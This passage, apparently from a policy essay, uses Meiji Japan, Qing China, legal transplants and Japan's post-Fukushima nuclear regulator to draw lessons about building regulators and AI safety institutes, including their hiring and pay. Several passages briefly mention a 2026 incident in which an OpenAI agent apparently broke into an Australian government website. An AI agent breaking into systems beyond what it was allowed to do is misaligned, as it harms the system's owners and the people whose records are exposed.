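The top line multiplies the two numbers for each word and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose there were only three words, "spindle", "steam" and "smoke", and the patents scored (3, 4, 0), a yarn manual (4, 3, 0) and a charcoal manual (0, 3, 4). Each list has a length of 5, so the yarn manual's similarity to the patents is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the charcoal manual's is 12/25 = 0.48. Real texts contain thousands of different words, so the actual scores were much lower. Textile yarn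 had the highest score, 0.146, while firewood and charcoal scored about 0.007.

For results, Juhász and colleagues used trade. They assembled export figures for 93 industries in 37 regions, every five years from 1880 to 1910, out of the records of Japan, the United States, Belgium and Italy. Where a region had left no usable export data, they relied on what those four countries had recorded buying from it. They then estimated

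export growth of industry k in region i = α + β × (patent relevance of industry k) + error

where α is a region's general rate of export growth and β shows how much faster its exports grew in industries closer to the patents. They estimated β separately for Japan and for other groups of regions.

| Regions | Change in yearly export growth when patent relevance is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
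| Japan | +12.1 percentage points |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 points |
| All other regions | −7.0 points |

The standard deviation measures how widely the industries' scores were spread. The effect in Japan is very large. Over 25 years, exports growing by 5% a year would a little more than triple, while exports growing by 17% a year would increase about fiftyfold. Growth that fast was possible only because many Japanese industries had exported almost nothing to begin with. The estimated effect on productivity was smaller, at 1.2 percentage points a year. Patent relevance explains only about 11% of the differences in export growth among Japanese industries, so other factors also mattered a good deal.

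The table only partly supports Juhász and colleagues' conclusion that Japan resembled the countries that already had technical books. In patent-heavy industries, regions speaking the four European languages did 7.8 points better than regions without technical books. But the figure for those European-language regions alone, the sum of two of the published coefficients, is close to zero. Juhász and colleagues expect a smaller effect in those regions than in Japan because Japan started late and had more to learn from British patents. That is plausible, but it also means that Japan is the only place where the data show a large positive effect.

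The result for Japan is fairly robust. It holds among manufacturing industries alone, and it doesn't depend on textiles or on sales to Asia. Patents from later decades and from the United States give similar estimates. Controlling for each industry's use of steam power makes little difference.

### How strong is the causal claim?

A correlation between patents and exports could have other causes, such as an older Japanese strength in textiles. Juhász and colleagues therefore measured export growth from 1875 to a series of later years. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in the industries closest to British patents, as they did in regions without technical books. Over the period to 1890, there was no clear relationship between closeness to patents and export growth. By 1895 the relationship was positive and statistically strong, and it stayed so until 1910. A long-standing advantage,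 such as high literacy before 1868, would not explain why the relationship changed direction.

Patent relevance comes entirely from English-language texts and is the same for every country, so it does not depend on which subjects Japanese translators chose. A count of the Japanese books about each industry might only have shown that translators chose subjects in which Japan was already doing well.

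Other developments in Japan at about the same time are harder to rule out as causes. Juhász and colleagues argue that the Meiji reforms can't explain a change that began only in the 1880s, because most of the reforms came earlier, many of them by 1875. But reforms can take years to work, so their timing doesn't rule them out.

| Development | Date |
|---|---|
| Japan opens to Western trade | 1858 |
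| Compulsory elementary schooling begins | 1872 |
| Land tax reform | 1873 |
| Engineering college produces its first graduates | late 1870s |
| Government starts trying to sell its factories | 1880 |
| Technical books in the national library quadruple | 1880 to 1890 |
| Bank of Japan opens | 1882 |
| Manufactured goods begin to rise as a share of exports | 1884 |
| Government paper money becomes convertible into silver | by January 1886 |
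| Patent relevance clearly predicts Japanese export growth | by 1895 |

By the early 1880s, children who had started school in 1872 were entering factories, the first engineering graduates had a few years' experience, and private owners were taking over factories that the state had run badly. The currency may also have helped. *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?* (Mitchener, Shizume and Weidenmier, 2008) describes how silver lost value against gold while Japan's money was tied to silver, which made Japanese goods cheaper in countries on the gold standard. But a weak currency helps most exporters, so it doesn't readily explain why the industries closest to British patents gained most. Schools and engineers could explain that, because they would have mattered most where the technology was new.

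The growth in technical books is hard to separate from these other changes. Translations were a minority of the technical books in Japanese, since there were only 608 by 1900 and the national library already held 2,823 technical books in 1890. Japanese authors must have written most of the rest. Some of them had probably learned their subject abroad or from foreign teachers, in which case the book counts partly measure how well the study missions and hired experts had worked. Growing industries also give people a reason to write and buy books about them, and manufactured goods began to rise as a share of exports before the surge in publishing ended.

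Juhász and colleagues support their case with research that found little effect from other reforms. The best-known example, *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk* (Sussman and Yafeh, 1998), examined the interest that London investors demanded on Japanese government bonds between 1870 and 1914. It found that investors did not respond immediately to new institutions such as the central bank and the constitution. It also found that Japan's adoption of the gold standard in 1897 reduced the perceived risk, and that its alliance with Britain in 1902 and victory over Russia in 1905 helped it to borrow more. Mitchener and colleagues used more complete bond data and found little evidence that even the gold standard had lowered Japan's borrowing costs.

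Sussman and Yafeh's finding is a good reason to doubt that foreign investors rewarded Japan for its constitution, but it doesn't show that the reforms before 1880 did nothing for manufacturing. Bond prices reflect whether investors expect a government to repay them, and a new school system could transform a country's factories over twenty years without changing that expectation much. Sussman and Yafeh also allow that institutions may matter in the long run.

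Juhász and colleagues describe codification as necessary but not sufficient for industrialisation. Their data fit that description, but Japan is the only country in the data that went from few technical books to many within a couple of decades, and one case can't rule out other routes. Some techniques spread within Japan without books. The state's silk mill at Tomioka, which opened in 1872, trained daughters of former samurai, who then taught silk reeling in their home regions. I would not expect a complicated industry to spread across a country that way, and the evidence that Japan needed written knowledge in its own language is reasonably good. We don't know how much of Japan's growth came from books rather than from the teachers and schools that accompanied them.

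### Korea and China copy the policy

Two later governments had leaders who had studied in Japan and admired its methods. Park Chung Hee, who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, had graduated from a Japanese military academy. His government founded the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, whose first director described its job as selecting and acquiring the technologies that companies needed. The number of researchers in government institutes rose from 2,135 in 1965 to 5,628 in 1970. The number of Korean technical books, which had been below 100 in 1950, also multiplied. Income per person began a long rise soon after Park took power.

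Zhou Enlai, China's premier from 1949, had spent two years in Japan as a young man. He called for specialised institutions to collect, summarise and print scientific work from around the world. The number of Chinese technical books rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translated from Russian. Yet Chinese incomes in 1961 were barely higher than in 1950, and sustained growth began only after 1976. Juhász and colleagues attribute this delay to the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaigns that wrecked much of the economy and led to the persecution of many educated people.

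China is good evidence that books alone are not enough. Korea is less informative, because Park's government also supported particular industries, and those policies appear to have raised growth too. Juhász and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of books in either country.

### What an AI regulator could write down

Officials could write down some of what a regulator needs to know about frontier AI, such as how to run a test, which mistakes make its results misleading, and what happened in past incidents. New recruits could then learn the work without a developer's help, and the regulator would lose less knowledge when a tester left. Regulators also face a version of the problem that Japan's dictionaries solved. In the Medicare case, people disagreed about whether to call what OpenAI's agent had done a "hack". If each developer defines "incident" or "safeguard" differently,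 officials cannot easily compare their reports, so somebody with authority over all the developers has to set the definitions.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for governments overseeing frontier AI than it was for Japan. Anyone could buy a spinning manual, and Japan's patent office collected summaries of British, American, French and German patents. Juhász and colleagues left secret knowledge out of their measure because it is much harder to pass on at a distance. Translating published AI research into plain language would help officials, but it would not reveal developers' training methods, unreleased models or internal failures. A government can order developers to write down some of this information and hand it over, but officials still have to know what to ask for.

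Written knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly. A 2023 guide to testing chatbots would have been little help with an agent that broke into a government website in 2026. Technical knowledge stayed useful for longer in Meiji Japan. Patents from before 1852 still helped predict which Japanese exports would grow in the years to 1910, countries in that era took up new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and a Japanese mill owner in 1885 could profit from a thirty-year-old manual. Some material on AI does last, such as the statistics of sound testing or a record of which company assurances later proved wrong, but the rest needs constant revision by people who are still doing the work. A regulator would therefore have to rely more on people than Meiji Japan did, both those it hires from developers and those it sends to work inside them. These people would need to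 write up what they learn within weeks.

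## Why imported technology and institutions failed elsewhere

China bought foreign weapons and hired foreign experts in the nineteenth century, but it lost a war to Japan in 1894–95, and a revolution in 1911 ended the Qing dynasty, which had ruled since 1644. China had seemed better placed than Japan to respond to the Western navies that both countries faced. The Qing ruled far more people and wealth, and they appointed the governors of all their provinces, whereas Japan's shogun had only partial control over about 260 domains.

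### Why China changed more slowly

*Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) argues that imported technology and institutions failed in China because of the country's earlier success. China had been the strongest state in Asia for centuries, so its leaders and officials had good reason to think their way of governing worked, and many of them profited from it. Haym and Motin call this embeddedness. Japan had been a minor power since 1600 and had less success to be attached to.

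Embeddedness makes leaders slow to believe that foreign practices are better, and it makes the elites who would have to carry out a reform, such as senior officials and regional power brokers, slow to unite behind it. A country needs both groups to change quickly. The table shows what Haym and Motin expect in each situation and the periods they assign to it.

| | Elites united | Elites divided |
|---|---|---|
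| Leaders believe in the new practices | Adoption (Japan after 1868) | Limited reform or none (China in 1898 and after 1901) |
| Leaders do not believe in them | Limited reform or none (Japan, 1853–68) | Decline or collapse (China from the 1860s) |

The evidence on China's leaders is strong. In the 1860s the dominant view at court was that China could beat the Europeans if it wanted to, and had lost only because it held back. Cixi, the empress dowager who dominated the court until 1908, did not allow railways to develop until 1889. In 1898 the emperor announced sweeping reforms, including a constitution, but conservatives stopped them with a coup that September. The court committed itself to deep reform only after foreign armies took Beijing in 1900.

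By the late nineteenth century, the Chinese state could not count on its own officials. It collected about 30 million taels of silver a year in 1800 and barely more in 1890, although one reformer thought it could raise five or six times as much. When the government increased taxes after a civil war, provincial administrators quietly granted reductions that offset the increase. In Japan, by contrast, the lords surrendered their domains to the emperor in 1869, and the new government replaced them with prefectures under central control.

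The theory fits these facts, but two countries are too few to test it. A theory unrelated to the real causes would still have had an even chance of ranking them correctly. China and Japan also differed in other ways that could explain the result. During the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864, the Qing court let local elites raise their own armies, and local governments began to tax trade to pay for them. These elites would have had little reason to obey Beijing afterwards, whatever they thought of Western methods. Many Chinese also regarded the Manchu ruling family as barbarians, so the nationalism that helped unite Japan's elites was of little use to the Qing.

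Haym and Motin accept that leaders' beliefs are nearly impossible to separate from elite unity. They also detect embeddedness largely by resistance to reform, which is what they want embeddedness to explain. Some of the placements in their table are doubtful too. They count Japan's elites as united between 1853 and 1868, yet they describe feuds among lords and samurai in those years, and the period ended in civil war. They predict only limited change from China's reforms of the 1900s, but the central government collapsed afterward.

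They suggest the Ottoman Empire as another case. Its past military glory made it slow to notice European advances, and its leaders began extensive reforms in 1839, about a decade after a decisive defeat by Russia. China took some forty years to begin such reforms after its defeat in 1860. The Ottomans had been in decline for much longer by then, so the comparison doesn't refute the theory, but long dominance clearly doesn't determine how long the delay lasts.

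The more modest claim, that past success makes an organisation slow to notice when its methods stop working, is plausible well beyond China. Haym and Motin mention American carmakers, which took years to adapt to Toyota's methods despite fierce competition. A government that has regulated medicines or aircraft well could make the same mistake with AI, for instance by approving a model once and assuming it will behave the same way after the developer connects it to new tools.

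### Modern weapons in an old army

From the 1860s, a group of Qing officials tried to modernise China's weapons while leaving its institutions mostly alone. They called this self-strengthening. They set up arsenals and shipyards in Shanghai, Fuzhou and other cities and brought in foreign advisers. Duties on foreign trade paid for much of the effort.

An early Chinese attempt to buy a modern fleet failed because the government would not have controlled the ships it had paid for. Horowitz's *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949* describes how Horatio Nelson Lay, a Briton who ran China's customs, bought a flotilla of steam gunboats in 1862 for use against the Taiping rebels and hired a British naval officer to command it. When the flotilla reached China, Qing officials discovered that the officer had agreed in writing to take orders only from Lay. They dismissed Lay and sent the ships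 back without using them in battle.

Making weapons at home avoided that problem but left others. A gunboat is useful only with a trained crew, officers who follow orders and a steady supply of money. The self-strengtheners did not try to reorganise the military, because its structure fitted the existing administration and economy. The armies that had beaten the Taiping rebels were funded locally and loyal to local commanders, so better rifles could strengthen a regional army without giving Beijing a national one. Officials still rose through the traditional civil service examination, which the court abolished only in 1905, and most had little training to help them judge an engine or a shipyard's accounts.

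Interest in deep military reform also faded among many officials after the rebels lost in 1864, because they worried more about unrest at home than about foreign powers. Conservatives prevented self-strengthening from becoming national policy. Kang Youwei, who advised the emperor during the reforms of 1898, thought superficial changes would fail again and China had to change its institutions first.

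Most of the Meiji government's factories also lost money, so poor factory performance was probably not the decisive difference between Japan and China. But Japan disbanded the domain armies, introduced conscription in 1873 and used the new army to defeat a samurai rebellion four years later. Its private investors also learned from the state's mistakes. China's new equipment went to organisations that had little reason to adapt to it. A ministry would do much the same if it bought testing software and computing power for AI oversight but kept promoting officials for closing files on time.

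### The Customs Service and the state around it

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service shows that a foreign-run office can work very well for decades without the rest of the government learning much from it. It began as an emergency measure in 1854, after rebels seized Shanghai and drove out the customs collectors. Foreign diplomats had inspectors appointed to assess the duties that China's treaties allowed. The Qing government kept the arrangement and in the 1860s extended it to every port open to foreign trade. The Service was part of the Chinese state, but foreigners, most of them British, managed it.

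The Chinese Maritime Customs Service's inspectors worked out what each foreign ship owed, and the merchants paid that sum to Chinese customs banks. The inspectors also reported their assessments to Beijing, so the central government knew how much the banks should have received. Officials therefore had fewer chances to steal, and Beijing controlled this revenue better than any other tax. Robert Hart, who replaced Lay in 1863 and remained in charge until 1908, recruited staff by examination in Europe and America and expected them to learn Chinese. The historian Hans van de Ven puts the service's contribution at 30 to 50% of central revenue (*Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*).

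Hart told his foreign staff that they worked for a Chinese service and must respect Chinese officials. But forty years after he took over, he had made no serious effort to bring Chinese employees into management. In the 1860s and 1870s he could plausibly say that too few had the language skills or education. According to Horowitz, that was no longer true by the 1910s, yet Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, still refused to recruit or promote Chinese staff to positions of authority. Ding Guitang, the first Chinese person in the Service's top leadership, became deputy head in the 1940s, nearly ninety years after the Service was founded.

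Hart's advice to other parts of the government also achieved little. In 1865 he wrote a long memorandum in Chinese that criticised corruption and inefficiency and called for tax reform and better technical education of officials. Horowitz's *Politics, Power and the Chinese Maritime Customs* (2006) reports that the court sent it to senior officials for comment, and that it had little impact at the time. One likely reason is that the people who would have had to act on his advice stood to lose by it. Hart wanted a central navy and a reformed land tax, and *Yorgos Moraitis on Robert Hart and his Loyalties, Neither Chinese Nor British* points out that these plans would have bypassed the provincial governors.

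The best evidence of how far the methods spread comes from a change in 1902 to China's second customs system, the Native Customs, which taxed trade carried on traditional Chinese vessels. After the Boxer War of 1900, foreign governments demanded a huge indemnity and had the Maritime Customs take over some Native Customs stations to help pay it. The Maritime Customs took the stations within 50 li (about 25 kilometres) of its own, and the rest stayed under Chinese authority. At the 24 main stations and 120 substations it took over, it wrote down the tax rules, simplified procedures, and tackled corruption and overstaffing.

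*Circle of fortune* (Jin, 2023) reports that one of these stations, Santuao, collected 11,000 taels a year before the takeover and 80,000 in 1906. Revenue doubled at two others in Fujian province. Such figures survive for only a few stations, because most had no official bookkeeping before 1902, and people may have mainly recorded the successes. Jin also compared 116 counties near Maritime Customs stations. Between 2000 and 2010, counties where the Service had taken over a Native Customs station were 48% brighter at night than the others, a common measure of economic activity, and their firms and officials appeared less corrupt.

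This comparison is stronger than most historical ones because the 25-kilometre rule, not a station's promise, determined which stations changed hands. But only 16 of the 116 counties had such a station, and those 16 were closer to the ports where foreigners traded. Jin adjusted for that distance, but a century of other influences is hard to remove completely. If the effect is real, it suggests that the methods did not spread far by example. If stations just outside the line had copied their neighbours, Jin should have found little difference between the two groups of counties.

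The Service did lead to similar organisations under other management. It set up China's modern post office, which later became separate. In 1913 foreign banks lent £25 million to the new Chinese republic and, as security, demanded a similar body to collect the salt tax. *From Colonial India to Semi-Colonial Republican China* (Strauss, 2023) describes how Richard Dane, a retired official from British India who knew no Chinese, built this body, the Salt Inspectorate. It raised much more than the loan required. Chinese and foreign officials held equal rank at the top, and in the 1930s reformers in China's own finance ministry used it as a model. This is the clearest case of the skill reaching the ordinary Chinese state, but it came some eighty years after foreigners began assessing customs in Shanghai, and the model was an office that Chinese officials had helped to run.

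Both bodies protected themselves from the politics around them, which probably kept them honest. This separation also gave other officials few chances to learn from them and left the government with less control. China had pledged its customs revenue to foreign lenders, and during the 1911 revolution the Service began to collect the money itself and hold it for them. Aglen later wrote that the Service ultimately depended on the foreign powers, not the Chinese government. Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire had similar bodies, and Strauss explains that creditors demanded them when a state was in danger of default.

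Meiji Japan paid foreigners to train their own replacements, while the Customs Service had no comparable plan for replacing its managers. A government that pays outside specialists to test AI models could get reliable results for years and still have no staff who could run a test or tell when the specialists were wrong.

### Foreign laws that nobody used

Governments can import rules as well as machines and managers. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard studied 49 countries, most of which received their modern legal system from abroad in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. They classed ten as origins, which had mostly developed their own law, and 39 as transplants. They called a transplant receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or its people already knew the basic principles. By their count, 11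 were receptive and 28 were not.

Japan was receptive to Western law, reorganising its courts in the 1870s, introducing Western rules gradually through court cases, and comparing foreign systems before adopting full codes. The early drafts followed French law, while the final civil code relied mainly on German law and left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. It dropped a rule requiring state approval of new corporations while most of Europe still had one, and restored it at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed theirs. The legislative records contain no reasons for either change.

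To measure how well law worked in practice, Berkowitz and colleagues used surveys from 1980 to 1995 that scored each country from 0 to 10 on five questions. They combined the scores into one index:

legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the courts + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken contracts

A country with full marks would score about 22. The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the single combination of several measures that captures the most variation among them, in this case 85%.

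Berkowitz and colleagues then estimated how the index varied with how a country had received its law, its legal family, and its membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Unreceptive transplants scored 3.0 points lower than other countries, while receptive transplants did about as well as the countries where the law originated. French law was associated with a score 2.1 points lower, so how a country had received its law mattered somewhat more than which legal family it came from. Countries with weaker legality were also poorer. Through this link, unreceptive transplantation was associated with roughly 63% lower income per person (a fall of about 1.0 in its natural logarithm).

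Berkowitz and colleagues found no significant difference between the origin and transplant groups in 19 of 22 comparisons of how well the written law protected shareholders and creditors. The groups did differ in how courts and officials applied the law. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

Berkowitz and colleagues explain this by the demand for law. People use a law that makes sense to them, and then want good courts and lawyers to apply it. If they find it alien, they settle matters in other ways, and the courts get little practice or support.

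The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The surveys date from long after most of the laws arrived, and deciding whether a country had "adapted" a law takes judgement. Colonies with heavy European settlement could count as receptive because the settlers already knew the law, but the settlers also brought money, schools and trade links. The effect of receptiveness is also hard to separate from that of OECD membership, since only 4 of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries.

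### AI safety institutes after Britain's

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments in poor countries often cannot carry out their own policies, call the general problem isomorphic mimicry. A government copies the visible form of a successful organisation, such as its statute and departments, but lacks the ability to do its work. The term comes from biology, where some harmless snakes escape predators because they look like venomous ones. Mimicry can last a long time because donors and foreign governments can more easily see that a new agency exists than tell whether it works.

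Several governments have founded AI safety institutes since Britain set up AISI in 2023. To function, an institute needs people who can test models, money for computing, access to unreleased models, and results that others can examine. A government can give an institute a name, a host ministry and a seat at international meetings without providing these. Australia already had an institute at the time of the Medicare breach, but the government announced only afterwards that it would assess models under the new regime.

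*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, is the most recent comparison across countries. It reports that Britain has published evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems, Singapore has an environment for trying out evaluations of generative AI, Japan has guidelines for business, and South Korea has a general AI law that took effect in January 2026. An institute in Beijing has published a set of safety tests. These are useful, but guidelines and laws do not show that a government can examine a frontier model itself.

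Institutes from several countries also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which AISI described in July 2025, and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. Shared methods let an institute with few staff start from procedures that others have already tried. But the network cannot by itself give a member access to an unreleased model or the staff to test it.

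The conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries by grading each on 22 indicators, using a five-step scale and public documents up to 31 August 2026. It counted the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Area | Share of grades in the top two steps |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% |
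| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including for agents, open models and supply chains | 27% |

The individual indicators show a similar gap. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting AI standards, and 14 for taking part in international bodies. Eleven had them for safety research, six for reporting incidents, and five for controlling how AI systems are deployed. A country can reach the top two grades on deployment only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. This requirement tests whether oversight works in practice, although the decision could come from a privacy regulator and have little to do with the most dangerous models.

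Mimicry would produce this pattern, but honest institutions would probably show it too in their first few years, because a parliament can pass a law faster than an agency can train a testing team. A single assessment can't distinguish the two, but repeated ones could, because an honest institute should publish more and better tests each year, while a mimic would keep producing strategies and meetings.

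The grades probably also flatter governments. They measure a whole country's readiness, so a company's report on attempts to break its own model can raise its home country's grade for testing. France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU rules without any separate effort of their own. But a government that tests models in secret gets no credit for it. The assessment also involved people with interests in the subject. The head of the Beijing institute co-led it with a Cambridge researcher, and contributors came from AI companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It is still useful for showing that there are more rules than tests, even when the grading is generous.

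Receptiveness may matter for AI institutes as it did for law. AISI developed in the country where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and it tests what developers agree to show it. A country that copies its design without similar relationships with developers could have a well-run laboratory with little to test. Japan's lawmakers compared several foreign systems before they chose one, and a government planning an institute could likewise first work out which job its officials most need done. For Australia in September 2026, that job was probably reading server records and questioning a foreign company's account of a breach.

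### Rival states and private companies

Qing China and Meiji Japan faced rival states that could invade them, and Haym and Motin expect countries to copy successful practices mainly because they fear defeat. War also showed which reforms had worked, and it exposed the weaknesses of China's navy. An AI regulator deals with companies, and it can look competent while failing for years without any comparable shock. If its tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody may find out until someone uses it. A government that relies on fear to drive learning could therefore wait too long to reform.

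Governments can also pass laws that require a developer to hand over records or open a model to inspection, a power that neither China nor Japan had over Britain or the United States. This power is greatest in the developer's home country. Australia can legislate for OpenAI's business there, but most of the company's staff and records are in the United States. Australia's main leverage is therefore access to its market, and a country with a small market has less leverage.

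Haym and Motin limit their theory to large states because reform might not have made a weak state such as nineteenth-century Korea strong enough to survive. Small countries that oversee AI have better options, because an allied institute can share its test results. But they still need a few people who can judge whether those tests were sound and whether the results apply to how their own hospitals, banks and ministries use the model.

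## Recruiting and keeping specialists

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactors' cooling failed, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament (NAIIC) reported in 2012 that the causes of the accident had been foreseeable, and that the regulators "lacked the expertise and the commitment" to keep nuclear power safe.

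### Japan's nuclear regulator before the accident

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Many of its officials were generalists whom the ministry moved to a new post every two or three years, soon after they had begun to understand reactors. Their promotions depended on the same ministry, which wanted the reactors to keep running. NISA relied on the power companies for much of its technical judgement.

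NAIIC found the results in several of NISA's decisions. NISA accepted a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for estimating tsunami heights without checking its validity, although power companies had improperly helped to choose it. NISA told the companies that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the report explaining why. It left them to design their own measures against severe accidents, and these were weaker than the equipment for normal operation. After new earthquake guidelines were issued in 2006, NISA told operators to reassess their plants. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, postponed its own deadline from June 2009 to January 2016. It had not reinforced any of reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck.

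This is close to what McCarty's model predicts, where an agency that can't work out the effects of its own rules accepts the firm's practice. NAIIC also thought that the lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power, and it knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it. Better engineers in the same ministry might have kept quiet too. Expertise would have helped most where NISA had to answer a technical argument, such as TEPCO's calculation that a large tsunami was improbable, which NAIIC judged biased.

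AISI and its American counterpart also belong to departments that promote the AI industry. Neither body decides whether a company may release a model, so their conflict of interest is less serious than NISA's was. But a tester who hopes for promotion elsewhere in the department has some reason not to embarrass the department.

### What the reform changed

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2014 the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which had done technical analysis for NISA, so the analysts now worked for the people who made the decisions. NAIIC had also asked for a "no-return rule", under which staff who joined the regulator could not go back to ministries that promoted nuclear power. Parliament adopted the rule but allowed exceptions in the first five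 years, though NAIIC had wanted none.

Creating a new nuclear regulator, the NRA, did not immediately give Japan the skilled staff it needed. Almost three years after the Fukushima accident, NRA commissioner Oshima wrote in *A Fresh Start of Nuclear Safety Regulation and International Perspective* that the agency urgently needed to strengthen its staffing. In January 2016 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, reviewed the NRA and found its inspections inflexible. Japan had about 150 inspectors with two weeks of training, while the United States had 1,000 with two years, according to Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review*. An IAEA mission had raised the inspection problem in 2007, and a Japanese official admitted in Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016) that Japan had done nothing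 about it.

This time the NRA acted, announcing that it would nearly double its inspection staff, send some of them to train in the United States and revise the law. The IAEA returned in 2020 and concluded that Japan had strengthened its inspections (World Nuclear News, *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*). By then the NRA was more than seven years old. It had started with a great deal of public attention, an established science and an existing group of engineers it could take over whole. Few AI regulators will have all three.

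The NRA's staffing alone may not explain its independence, because strictness was also popular. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2017) reports that the share of survey respondents who thought nuclear power was necessary fell from 49.1% in 2010, before the accident, to 15.7% in 2011. Some experts think the NRA has been too strict. George Apostolakis, who was a US nuclear regulator at the time of the accident, said the NRA was "really killing the industry", as quoted in a ten-year review by the International House of Japan (2026). His complaint was about cost, and the industry would probably say the same of any regulator that had stopped deferring to it. But inexperienced officials may also demand too much, because it takes judgement to know which risks can safely wait.

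The skills are now declining again. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Third Medium-Term Goals* (2025) calls hiring and training pressing problems because Japan's population is shrinking and the staff who dealt with the accident are retiring. The agency plans to train students in the field, recruit both graduates and experienced people, and send staff to international bodies. It also wants veterans of the accident to teach newer colleagues, so that they learn its lessons with "a sense of urgency" and not only as facts.

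### Where governments lose candidates

Government jobs can be hard for AI researchers to find. Civil services usually grade jobs by how many people the holder manages or how much money she controls, so a brilliant researcher who manages nobody fits badly into the system. The job may also be advertised under a generic title that she would never search for. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some recent US adverts for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI did not mention AI or technology. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government had advertised since 2016 referred explicitly to AI skills. Applicants also need to know how federal hiring works, which favours people who already work in government.

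The grade then fixes the salary, and candidates with offers from developers may drop out at that point. Others give up while they wait. AI companies normally take one week to get a new employee from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The US government has typically taken about a hundred days to fill a post, and a security clearance can add months. Many candidates can't apply at all, because most federal civil service jobs are open only to US citizens and a large share of AI researchers in the United States were born abroad.

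Specialists who join may leave because they have few chances of promotion. Promotion usually means managing people, so a good tester must stop testing to earn more. Brookings lists limited career advancement among the main barriers, alongside slow hiring and low pay.

These losses multiply. Take an invented case with five stages: finding the advert, accepting the salary, waiting for the offer, getting a clearance, and staying for more than two years. If each stage keeps 70% of good candidates, the share left at the end is

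0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or 17 people out of every 100. If the government raises salaries so that the pay stage keeps 90%, it ends up with 22. If it leaves pay as it is but improves the other four stages to 85%, it ends up with 37. Pay gets most of the attention in public debate, but a government that can't match developers' salaries still has a good deal to gain from a quicker offer and a clearer advert.

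### The pay gap

Few official figures compare pay for the same job in government and at a developer, but the gap is large at every level with available figures.

| Post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| AISI technical staff, 2025 adverts | about £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Director general for AI in the British government, 2026 | up to £174,000 |
| US federal chief AI officer, 2023 | at most $212,100 |
| Chief AI officer at a US company, 2023 median | about $300,000 |
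| Anthropic research engineers in the US, 2025 adverts | from just over $300,000 to more than $500,000 |

The figures for chief AI officers, who are in charge of an organisation's use of AI, come from Axios. It took the company median from Glassdoor, a website that collects salary data. The lowest-paid company officer on the site earned $223,184, which is more than the federal limit. Anthropic's figures leave out shares in the company, which can be worth more than the salary. A salary of £145,000 is about $190,000, well below the bottom of Anthropic's American range, though San Francisco pay is not a fair guide to what a researcher in London could earn.

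The second row helps explain why governments find it hard to pay more. The £174,000 is the salary for the director general who runs AI policy for the whole Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). The best-paid technical staff at AISI already earn within £29,000 of that. With a rise larger than £29,000, they would earn more than the officials they report to, which companies accept for star engineers but civil services generally don't.

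The United States solved a similar problem at its financial regulators by exempting them from the standard government pay scale. Congress let federal bank regulators set their own salaries in 1989. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the same power in 2002, when the agency's lawyers, accountants and examiners were leaving at roughly twice the rate of similar staff elsewhere in government. These agencies still pay less than Wall Street, but the gap is small enough that many people accept it in return for interesting work and regular hours. Congress could extend the same power to an AI regulator, but it would help less there. A bank examiner could earn perhaps double by moving to a bank, while an AI researcher may be able to earn several times her government salary in industry.

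Specialists will accept lower pay if the work is good enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government although it pays less than companies do. Their source, the Civil Service Commission, was not neutral, since it had approved the hiring scheme. But the work has clear appeal. AISI's staff test models before release alongside skilled colleagues, and their work informs ministers. If an institute lost access to unreleased models, it would probably soon lose staff too.

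### Britain's exemption from the ordinary rules

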